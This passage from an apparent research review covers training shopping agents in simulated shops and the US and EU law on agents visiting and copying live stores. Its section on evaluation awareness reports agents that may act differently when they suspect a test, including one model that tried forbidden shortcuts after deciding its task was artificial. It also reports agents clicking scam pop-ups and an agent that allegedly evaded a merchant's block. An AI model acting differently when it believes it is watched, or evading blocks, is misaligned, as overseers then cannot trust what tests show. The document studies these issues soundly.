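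A twin shop therefore seems suitable for comparing agents over many tasks, but not for predicting whether an agent will manage to buy a particular jacket from a particular store. Savadikar and colleagues also warn that a task may not test the same ability in both versions of the shop.

The evidence for anonymised shops is weaker because the same task can't run on a live store. GPT-5 completed 62.5% of the longer shopping trips in the anonymised shops and 60.4% on the live ones, but the trips were different, so the similar scores could be a coincidence.

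### Early trials on Amazon and eBay

WebShop (2022) was the first to test whether shopping skills transfer to real shops. Its developers ran three agents on Amazon and eBay without further training, using 100 of WebShop's test instructions, and scored the results by hand. One agent was a simple program that buys the first search result. The other two had learned in WebShop, one by imitating people and the other by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

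| Complete successes | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |

The trained agents kept most of their ability on both sites. On eBay, they succeeded three times as often as the simple program. On Amazon, they led by only six to eight points, which could be due to chance in a test of 100 instructions. The simple program did better on Amazon than in WebShop, probably because of its better search engine.

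Amazon was also a fairly easy test, because WebShop's products and instructions came from Amazon listings. The simple program is a different kind of agent, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of training. To do that, an experiment would test the same model on live sites before and after training in a simulation.

### Training on copied websites

Chae and colleagues ran such an experiment with VeriEnv. They trained two small models on successful runs from 97 copied websites, then tested them on the 220 usable tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which runs on live sites. They excluded the test websites from training so the models could not memorise them.

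Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 11.4% to 24.6%. This is good evidence that practice on copied sites can improve performance on unfamiliar live ones. But Qwen improved mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, and its success rate on the hardest tasks fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

Llama scored 24.1% after training on a pool of existing web-agent datasets, almost as high as after training on copied websites. Chae and colleagues think this was because the pool overlapped with the test. The same data made Qwen slightly worse.

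Online-Mind2Web covers many kinds of websites, so these results are weak evidence about shopping in particular. The clearest evidence on shopping comes from a smaller version of WebArena, which is itself simulated. Success rates in its shop rose only slightly, from 3.8% to 4.35% for Qwen and from zero to 4.35% for Llama. A rate of 4.35% corresponds to two successes in 46 tasks. The models improved much more on the administration site for shop owners, where Qwen went from 6.7% to 20% and Llama from 2.9% to 17.1%.

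Training on a copy of a specific site seems to work better. Chae and colleagues copied several of WebArena's sites and trained agents only on the copies, treating the originals as stand-ins for real services. The agents kept improving over successive rounds, especially on the shop and the administration site. This supports using replicas to prepare an agent for a known store, though both the originals and the copies were simulated.

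Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the copy faithfully reproduces how the site works. That condition is hard to meet, and even basic functions such as search did not always work on VeriEnv's copies.

### Shallow and detailed simulations

To test whether it matters how well a copy works, Microsoft researchers built a shallow and a detailed simulation of each of two live websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Tasks in the shallow versions were short and self-contained. In the detailed versions, early actions affected what the agent could do later, as when having an item in a shopping cart makes a discount code valid.

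The researchers trained one copy of a small model on the shallow versions and another on the detailed ones, then tested both on the live sites:

| Success on the live site | Before training | Shallow | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

The shallow training seems to have taught agents bad habits. Microsoft reports that agents trained this way tend to take unnecessary steps, loop and repeat actions that do nothing, because the easy simulation never penalised this behaviour. With detailed training, the agent ran out of steps on nine of the 37 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15.

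The harm from shallow training is less certain than the benefit of detailed training. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the five-point fall on Allrecipes amounts to one or two tasks, and the 17-point rise on Hugging Face to about six. Neither site is a shop. The tasks also differed along with the simulations, so longer tasks may account for some of the benefit. The researchers say that the experiment can't show how much the added detail helps.

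*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a language model to imitate the environments in which agents train, including a search engine. Agents trained with the imitation search engine did better than agents trained with a live one, and practice in entirely invented worlds also carried over to real searches. These results come from another field, but they offer some encouragement for anonymised shops, whose products are also invented. The gains shrank, however, when the language model received too little detail about the starting situation.

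### More shops or more practice

Microsoft also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 12 detailed simulations, none of them a general shop. Its average success rate in the simulations rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. On live sites it improved by only three to eight points:

| Live test and type of browser | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, ordinary data-centre browser | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| WebVoyager, hosted browser that avoids blocking | 66.5% | 71.5% |
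| Online-Mind2Web, ordinary data-centre browser | 29.5% | 37.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, hosted browser that avoids blocking | 40.5% | 43.4% |

A large improvement in a simulation can shrink to a small one on the live web. The researchers expected this because their simulations mostly involve work behind a login, while the live tests mostly involve finding public information. Training an earlier model on a simulation similar to the software-development site GitHub raised its success rate on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%.

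Changing the browser raised scores more than training did. Before any training, the hosted browser added 15.6 points on WebVoyager and 11 on Online-Mind2Web, because fewer sites blocked or slowed the agent. A low score on a live shop may reflect the shop's defences more than the agent's ability. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how ready merchants are for AI shoppers, makes the same point about failures on live sites. Recording which runs the shop blocked would help anyone comparing live and simulated scores.

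More training in the same simulations soon stopped improving results on live sites. When Microsoft increased the number of training runs from 6,400 to about 20,000, success on WebVoyager rose by less than a point and success on Online-Mind2Web fell by about three. Adding new simulations continued to help on WebVoyager. For shopping, this suggests that developers would do better to build more varied shops than to run more tasks in existing ones.

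Practising one difficult control can help too. Microsoft trained a model on hundreds of versions of date pickers and nested filters, the panels that let a customer narrow a search by several features at once. Its success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.8% on types of filter it had never seen, and from 29.5% to 34.3% on Online-Mind2Web. Filters are common in online shops and agents often fail to use them, so this training seems a promising and inexpensive way to improve agents.

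### What simulated shops leave out

Even a detailed simulated shop usually leaves out some of the things that make live shopping difficult:

| Missing feature | A problem the agent might meet in a live shop |
|---|---|
| Payment | The bank asks the customer to approve the charge |
| Login | The session expires and the cart is empty |
| Advertising | A sponsored product appears above a better match |
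| Personalisation | The shop recommends products based on earlier purchases |
| Stock changes | The last jacket sells out before checkout |
| Network faults | The page loads without a working "Add to cart" button |

Individual simulations include some of these features. WebArena's customer is logged in, for example, and WebMall has a checkout. But *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) warns that simulations only approximate payment processing, so an agent may struggle on the real system even if the pages look identical.

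ShopGym also leaves out sponsored products, recommendations and customer service. Because its brands are invented, it can't test whether an agent favours a famous brand over a better product.

### Network faults

*WAREX* (2025) tested web agents on websites that malfunction. It uses a program between the agent and the website to delay pages, replace them with error messages or hold back the scripts that make their buttons work. Its developers, from Stanford University and Microsoft, used it with WebArena, REAL and the live sites in WebVoyager. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

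In the network test, the agent met a ten-second delay and an error page. A person would probably refresh the page. Many agents gave up instead, and on WebArena the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2. The developers then repeated the test with an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error:

| Success rate | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
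| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

This advice almost eliminated the problem on WebVoyager, helped somewhat on WebArena and didn't help on REAL. The tests used different agents as well as different sites, so it isn't clear why the effect varied. Server errors also cut success to 5.3% on WebArena, 7.1% on REAL and 30% on WebVoyager.

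These falls aren't an estimate of how much worse an agent would do in a live shop. The developers added faults to the tasks, whereas a real shop works properly most of the time. Newer models may also recover better. The experiment does show that a normal score in a simulated shop can hide a simple weakness, because the agent never has to recover from an error.

Adding faults to a simulation doesn't always reproduce their effect on live sites. Delayed scripts hurt agents more on the simulated sites of WebArena and REAL than on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many more scripts and so depend less on any one of them.

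The developers also showed agents a pop-up on REAL's sites. It offered free bitcoin, and its button led to a prank website. Agents clicked the button in 87% to 98% of the tasks, depending on the model. One agent with a task on Omnizon then searched for a laptop on the prank site.

Newer tests build in disturbances. *StressWeb* (2026) systematically changes controlled websites to find out what makes an agent fail. Someone building a simulated shop could similarly add sold-out products or expired sessions, which would keep most of the control a simulation offers while covering more of what happens in a live shop.

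### Agents that suspect a test

An agent might also behave differently because it realises the shop isn't real. It could be careless with money it thinks doesn't exist, or unusually careful because it thinks someone is checking. Researchers call recognising a test in this way evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that it could stop a model's behaviour in tests from predicting its behaviour in real use.

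An agent has plenty of clues that a shop is simulated. The brand is unfamiliar, the web address may be odd, and the instructions may forbid the agent to check out. The twin-shop experiment is mildly reassuring, since GPT-5 took about as many steps and succeeded about as often on the live shops as on the simulated ones. But the tasks on both kinds of shop stopped at the cart, so the agent never had to decide whether to spend real money.

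The most relevant evidence on spending comes from *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 363 scam websites, including fake online stores, as safe local copies. It gave three models the same tasks with and without a statement that payments were real and irreversible. The statement reduced the scams' success rate by only one percentage point. A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams reduced it by 24 points.

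This suggests that the agents weren't falling for scams just because they thought the money was fake. However, the models may not have believed the statement, since a model that had already decided it was in a test could dismiss the statement as part of the test.

*Trilemma* (2026) examined what agents wrote about their situation in a different kind of test, where they had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Seven open-weight models filled 350 roles, and in 90 (26%) the agent suspected it was being evaluated. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90. After controlling for model, suspicious agents were about as likely to deceive as the others.

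But suspicion may still matter in some cases. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study of agents' misconduct, describes a model that tried forbidden shortcuts after concluding that its task was artificial. The researchers don't think such suspicions were the main cause of the behaviour they saw, though.

None of these studies compares an agent's real purchases with its simulated ones. A shop could make this comparison safely by letting an agent make small purchases under a strict spending limit, then giving it the same requests in a simulated copy of the shop. If the agent checked prices and delivery terms more carefully in one than in the other, the simulated results would not reliably predict how it handles a customer's money.

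## Permission to browse: automated visits to online shops

Even researchers who use simulated shops often send agents to live ones, to explore them or to check whether their results hold there. Some merchants don't want agents on their sites. Amazon has been trying since 2025 to keep out the AI start-up Perplexity's shopping agent. The main court ruling so far depends on which computer contacts the shop.

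### Two kinds of automated visit

"Unauthorised browsing automation" can refer to a builder sending a program to explore an existing shop and build a simulated one from it, or to a customer sending a finished agent to a live shop to buy something.

A customer's agent acts for someone who is entitled to use the shop, and it may bring the merchant a sale. The customer can let it use their computer, password and payment card, but it is less clear whether the agent also needs the merchant's permission.

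A builder's program does not visit a shop on a customer's behalf, so the builder has to rely on the merchant's permission or on the pages being open to everyone. A merchant could reasonably welcome shopping agents and still object to a laboratory studying the shop to imitate it.

### How a merchant can refuse agents

The mildest way to restrict automated visits is robots.txt, a public file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should avoid. Nothing forces a program to obey it, and the internet standard for these files states that they are not a form of access authorisation. Some companies make exceptions for visits that a user starts. Amazon's ordinary crawlers follow robots.txt, but Amazon warns that Amzn-User, which fetches web pages to answer customers' questions, "may not follow all robots.txt directives".

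Terms of service can form a contract. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) treat anyone who uses the site as having agreed to them, but a US court may not accept this for a visitor who never saw the terms. Agreement is easier to prove for a customer who accepted the terms when opening an account than for a program that read one product page. Breaking the terms can lead to a lawsuit, but it isn't a crime in itself.

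A shop can stop automated visits without going to court by using a technical block, such as a CAPTCHA or a refusal to serve a certain browser, at least until someone gets around it. It can also send a cease-and-desist letter, which is a formal demand to stop. The letter doesn't prevent further visits, but the recipient can no longer claim to have thought they were welcome.

The most serious threat is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law from the 1980s. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it after losing at least $5,000 in a year. In a case like Amazon's, the company must show that someone intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded the authorisation they had, and obtained information. Practically every computer on the internet counts as protected, so the two sides usually argue over what "accessed" and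 "without authorisation" mean.

### Amazon's rules for agents

Amazon has some of the most detailed rules for agents. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026) reproduces the wording from a version of the Conditions of Use dated May 2026. An agent must:

- include "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself
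- not hide that it is an agent, for example by "mimicking the speed or pattern of human keystrokes" or completing a CAPTCHA
- answer truthfully if the site asks whether it is a human or a computer
- not get around any measure that blocks or limits agents
- stay away if Amazon has asked it to.

Amazon has similar rules for the merchants on its site. It told them in a notice that their agents must identify themselves and stop on request, and that it will restrict the use of its materials for AI development. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* describes these changes as part of the sellers' contract.

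An older prohibition also applies to crawlers used to build simulated shops. According to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*, Amazon's terms forbid "data mining, robots" and similar automated tools for extracting information.

Obeying the identification rule makes an agent easy to block, which is why Amazon and Perplexity have fought so hard over the line of text that identifies an agent in a browser's requests.

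Other retailers seem more welcoming. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* cites research from September 2025 in which Amazon was the main exception among large British and American retailers. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting said almost all the merchants his firm speaks to were "very keen" to deal with agents. These merchants may be keener than average, and they were thinking of sales, not of builders who want to study their sites.

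### Amazon's complaint

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next.

The dispute began in November 2024, before Comet existed, when Amazon objected to a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and not to use agents in its store again without a deal.

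Comet appeared in July 2025, and Amazon soon detected its agent in the store. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked it when Perplexity refused, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the agent identified itself after the block.

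Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and a similar California law. It complained mainly that Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, so the agent looked like an ordinary customer. The company compared Perplexity to a burglar who uses "code rather than a lockpick", according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). It asked the court to ban Perplexity's agents from the store, order the destruction of data they had collected and award damages. Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000.

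Amazon also argued that the agent hurt customers. It might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Security researchers had shown that attackers could trick Comet into giving away private data. Amazon also had to find and remove the agent's ad views before billing advertisers, who pay to show ads to people.

Perplexity called the lawsuit bullying. It said that customers had the right to choose their own assistant and that their passwords stayed on their own devices. In its view, easier shopping would increase sales, but Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon's advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and it has competing tools, including "Buy For Me", which lets people shop across other brands. These interests give Amazon another reason to keep outside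 agents away, though its security concerns could still be valid.

### The March 2026 injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. At an earlier hearing, she had called it a close decision.

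Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains that the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it sent their friends promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and put up technical blocks, but Power Ventures continued. The Ninth Circuit held that continuing violated the CFAA, because Facebook could withdraw its permission even though the users had given theirs.

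For shopping, this means an agent needs the merchant's permission as well as the customer's, at least once the merchant has told it to stop. But the Ninth Circuit also said in *Power Ventures* that violating a website's terms of use does not by itself count as hacking.

The injunction banned Perplexity from using its agents in Amazon's accounts and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction.

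### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On August 4, 2026, a panel of three judges cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* Judge Milan Smith (2026) concluded for the panel that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

The companies agreed on how the software worked but not on who was acting. Perplexity argued that none of its computers had accessed Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers, unlike Safari, determined where to click, so Perplexity should answer for the Assistant's actions.

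The judges reached their conclusion in several steps:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
2. The question is then whether Perplexity used this tool to access Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court said that access means entering a computer system or a part of one.
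3. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the customer's computer and send instructions back to it.
4. The customer therefore accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges quoted the technical facts from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and several allies, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The brief supported Perplexity, but the judges found its description of the system the clearest.

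The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which a court interprets an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking, its customers might also be criminals for helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had wanted to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping assistant.

*Power Ventures* did not change the outcome, because the Ninth Circuit had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had discussed only authorisation. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users. That case only partly helped Perplexity, because the Assistant chooses links and buttons, while the extension passively recorded what the user saw.

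The step from the third point to the fourth is the most debatable. Someone who guides a visitor round a building by telephone hasn't entered it, however detailed the directions. But this comparison becomes less convincing the less the customer does. If the customer only types "buy me a rain jacket", Perplexity's servers make nearly all the choices.

The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. They considered the harm of a worse shopping experience abstract, especially for customers who had chosen to use the agent. Only one of the security risks in Amazon's evidence involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

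### What the ruling did not decide

The judges stressed that their decision covered only "access" under the two computer-crime laws and the facts in front of them. They left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself access a shop. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, they did not decide whether the visits were unauthorised or whether Amazon's losses met the $5,000 minimum. The ruling is preliminary, and a full trial could establish different facts.

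According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It could therefore sue for breach of contract, and it might sue its own customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, the customer is also the obvious person to blame for an unwelcome visit. A CFAA claim against a customer seems unlikely to succeed, given the judges' concern about criminalising customers, but that concern would not apply to a contract claim. Closing the customer's account would be much easier than suing.

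Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with automated buying software. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, and RMG helped by routing their requests through its own internet addresses. It is unclear whether the new ruling would have protected RMG. Goldman expects similar uncertainty about how much help makes an agent's supplier the legally responsible party.

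### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

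Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21, relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that conflicts with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If that statement was about which computers contact Amazon, the accusation is serious, because the August ruling depends on that fact.

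The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage. Meta had also declined a request to remove Amazon from the product.

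Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent that lists Amazon's products as part of its own service, but it fits less well when a customer who already has an Amazon account uses the agent much like a browser.

### When a builder's servers contact the shop

When a research team runs ShopGym's exploration phase on its own servers, the team writes the instructions, its browsers request the pages, and it keeps the results. No customer is involved. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the team itself accesses the shop, so the argument that worked for Perplexity would not help the team.

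The CFAA also requires that the access be without authorisation. The most useful precedent on this is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2022. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and carried on after LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court compared access restrictions to gates. A login page is a gate, but a public web page has "erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place", so the idea of entering it without authorisation doesn't fit.

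The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that *Power Ventures* applies only to information behind a login, and that a public product page stays public even if the visitor is logged in. Anyone can browse most of Amazon's product pages without an account. Judge Chesney, by contrast, focused on customers' private accounts. The August ruling did not settle this disagreement.

The table shows how the three decisions seem to apply to different visits. Only situations that match the decided cases have direct support, and *hiQ* was only a ruling on a preliminary injunction.

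| Visit | Who accesses the shop | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's agent uses a browser on the customer's computer | The customer | Developer probably not liable (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) |
| Customer's agent uses a browser on the developer's servers | Undecided | Greater risk for the developer |
| Builder explores public pages without an account | The builder | Probably no violation (*hiQ*) |
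| Builder uses an account after the merchant has withdrawn permission | The builder | Probably a violation (*Power Ventures*) |

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* similarly warns that agents carry more risk if they don't send their requests through the user's computer. This makes the law depend on a choice that a merchant may barely notice. If two agents opened the same pages and bought the same jacket, the developer of the one running in a data centre would have a weaker defence.

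Exploring a shop also involves a little more than reading LinkedIn profiles. ShopGym's agents type in the search box and put products in the cart, which may store data on the merchant's server. Shops usually let anyone do this without an account, so the gates argument probably still applies, but the court in *hiQ* didn't consider these actions.

CAPTCHAs are harder to classify, because any human can pass one without a name or password. Neither *hiQ* nor *Amazon v. Perplexity* settles whether solving one with a program counts as unauthorized access. A builder who does so clearly breaks Amazon's rules and takes a legal risk that a team reading unprotected pages avoids. The same caution applies to hosted browsers designed to avoid blocking, like those that raised agents' scores in Microsoft's tests.

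Contract law may be the greater danger for builders. After the 2022 ruling, the trial court found that hiQ's scraping had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled the case with a $500,000 judgment against it. A company can therefore lose a lawsuit over scraping even if it defeats the hacking claim. A merchant might also claim that the visits interfered with its servers, though in California it would generally have to show actual harm. Copyright law separately governs what a builder may copy from the pages.

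### The position in the EU

The Ninth Circuit's decisions have no force in the European Union, where the nearest equivalent to the CFAA is a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. It requires member states to punish people who intentionally access a computer system without the right to do so, at least if they infringe a security measure and the case isn't minor. Reading a public product page infringes no security measure, so it probably falls outside this minimum rule, though national laws can be stricter. Using someone's account without any permission is much more likely to be an offence. It is less clear whether it's an offence if the customer has given permission but the shop has refused it.

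In the EU too, a website can restrict the use of its data by contract, even if neither copyright nor the EU's special right in databases protects the data. The EU's Court of Justice held this in a 2015 case between the airline Ryanair and PR Aviation, a flight-comparison site. PR Aviation had ticked a box to accept Ryanair's terms. National contract law determines whether a visitor who only opens a page has agreed to the site's terms.

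A robots.txt file may carry more legal weight in the EU than in the United States. EU copyright law lets companies analyse online material automatically unless the owner has reserved its rights, which it can do with a machine-readable file. Research organisations have a broader exception.

The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, which ConductAtlas suggests may also be relevant to shopping agents, mainly concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. They don't obviously require an agent to identify itself to a shop's server, although they could matter if the agent chats with a human sales assistant.

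### Courtesy where the law is unclear

A builder can avoid most of these problems by asking the merchant first. Exploring one shop takes little of the merchant's time, and the builder can offer to show them the finished shop. Shopify, which helped create ShopGym, hosts online stores, so it can find willing merchants more easily than most laboratories can.

Like blocking, consent can bias a test on live shops, because merchants who agree may have friendlier or better-designed sites than those who refuse. This matters less for anonymised shops, because if a merchant whose store has an awkward filter refuses, the builder can look for another merchant who has one.

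Identification is harder, because a merchant may block an agent that identifies itself or show it a different page. Some research depends on not being recognised. In 2016, for example, ProPublica journalists used a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Amazon could have shown the program different results if it had identified itself. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that a broad reading of computer-crime law would discourage this kind of investigation.

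Most builders of simulated shops aren't investigating misconduct, so they can't use this excuse. They can put the project's name in the user-agent string, with a link to a page that explains the visits and gives a contact address. If a merchant refuses, the builders can choose another shop or, like Chae and colleagues, work from existing screenshots.

A customer's agent has a stronger claim to access, because the customer could do the same shopping by hand. It should still identify itself, since merchants need to tell agents from fraudsters and exclude agent visits from their advertising bills. But merchants can also use that identification to protect their own shopping tools from competition. Developers would have more reason to identify their agents if merchants promised to block those agents only for stated reasons, such as a security problem.

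The number of requests also matters. A single agent rarely burdens a shop. The limits in ShopGym's internal harness work out to about one step every 21 seconds, no faster than a person. But 10,000 training runs of 13 steps each would mean about 130,000 actions, with many agents working at once. Sending all of them to a small merchant's live shop would be inconsiderate even if it were legal. Exploring the live shop once, slowly, and then training in a simulated one causes far less trouble.

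Agents should also avoid clicking on sponsored products, because the advertiser may have to pay for each click. They should empty the cart before they leave, since some shops reserve the items in it. They should stop if the merchant asks them to, even on public pages where *hiQ* suggests that US hacking law would let them continue.

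## Copying a shop: design, brand and merchants' data

Being allowed to read a shop's pages doesn't give a builder the right to copy them. Different legal rules apply to the code, photographs, brand and product data, so a builder can solve one problem and still have several others.

### Which rights cover which parts

| Part of the shop | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Copyright, but not in what the code does | Much the same |
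| Photographs and descriptions | Copyright | Copyright |
| Layout | Weak copyright at most, sometimes a design patent | Copyright if original enough, design right |
| Name and logo | Trademark, plus copyright in an artistic logo | Much the same |
| Overall look | Trade dress, if distinctive and not functional | Design right, national unfair-competition law |
| Single facts, such as prices | None | None |
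| Product database as a whole | Copyright in an original selection or arrangement | The same, plus a special database right |
| Personal data in reviews | Some state privacy laws | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or what a program does. A builder can therefore write new code for a cart that slides out from the right, but can't copy the original shop's code. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a US appeals court held that even the menu of commands in a spreadsheet program was an unprotected "method of operation". The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that copyright does not protect a program's functions. These rules help builders of simulated shops, because agents mainly need to practise using menus, filters and carts, and don't need a particular merchant's photographs.

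Legal protection for a site's layout is less clear. The US Copyright Office does not register a website's layout as such. A merchant could instead claim trade dress, the distinctive look by which customers recognise a business. In *Blue Nile v. Ice.com* (2007), an online jeweller accused a rival of copying the look of its site, and a federal court declined to dismiss the claim at an early stage. But trade dress doesn't cover useful features, and many shops look alike, which makes a distinctive look harder to show. In the EU, a new and distinctive page design is protected against copying for three years without registration, or for up to 25 years if registered.

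The law lets anyone copy a single price, but it may restrict copying a whole catalogue. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory. The EU's database right, by contrast, lets the maker of a database forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part of it for 15 years, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents.

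Effort spent creating the data doesn't count, so a shop can't rely on the work of setting its own prices. A marketplace that collects and checks thousands of sellers' listings has a better claim. American companies with no base in the EU generally can't use this right.

The customer who wrote a review usually owns the copyright in it, and the review may contain personal data, such as a name or a remark about an illness. Where the GDPR applies, a builder needs a lawful reason to collect such data, even from a public page. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. A builder can avoid both the copyright and privacy problems by inventing the reviews.

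Small merchants may find it hard to enforce their copyright in the United States. internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward* explains that a copyright owner needs a completed registration, not just a pending application, before a court will consider an infringement claim. Many small shops have probably never registered their pages. EU copyright doesn't depend on registration.

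US copyright law can also block other kinds of claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected state-law claims by the social network X over the scraping of public posts, because X was trying to control the copying of text that belonged to its users. A shop that sued over copied reviews might face the same obstacle. Sookman (2025) reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* that federal copyright law also blocked an unjust enrichment claim in a New York case about training language models. According to ZwillGen's *Alternative Data*, website owners have responded by suing scrapers for getting around technical barriers, which US copyright law prohibits separately.

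### United Airlines and "Fly Unified"

In the summer of 2025, lawyers for United Airlines found an almost perfect copy of the airline's website. The Star reports that it had the same buttons and menus for booking flights, hotels and rental cars, and the same blue links for checking frequent-flyer miles and finding discounts. It also used United's name and logo. The start-up AGI had built it to train web agents.

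United sent AGI a takedown notice alleging that the site infringed United's copyrights. Div Garg, who runs AGI, promptly renamed the site "Fly Unified" and removed the logo. AGI also removed company names and logos from its other replicas. Garg says he isn't worried about further legal action from copyright holders.

John Qian, whose start-up Matrices also builds replicas, takes much the same view, but concedes the law isn't completely settled. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, is more doubtful and says these companies are "shooting first and asking questions later". She thinks training AI on such copies could infringe the original companies' copyrights, although courts may eventually allow it.

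AGI's changes address a trademark complaint better than the copyright complaint United made. Trademark law mainly prevents customers from mistaking one business for another. Passengers are less likely to mistake the site for United's now that the logo is gone, although "Unified" is still close to "United". Copyright doesn't protect names, but it could cover the original text and artwork on United's site, and perhaps the arrangement of its pages. Changing the name doesn't address any copying of those.

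If United sued, AGI would probably rely on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. A court would consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. AGI could argue that it copied a largely functional website for a new purpose, and that the replica doesn't take customers from United because nobody can book a real flight on it. United could reply that AGI copied nearly everything a visitor sees, for profit, and that airlines may want to sell licences for replicas.

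The Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) gives AGI some support. The court allowed Google to copy part of the Java programming interface so that programmers could use commands they already knew on a new system. An agent that practises on a replica similarly learns skills it can use elsewhere. But Google copied only 0.4% of the interface's code, while AGI imitated most of a website's visible design.

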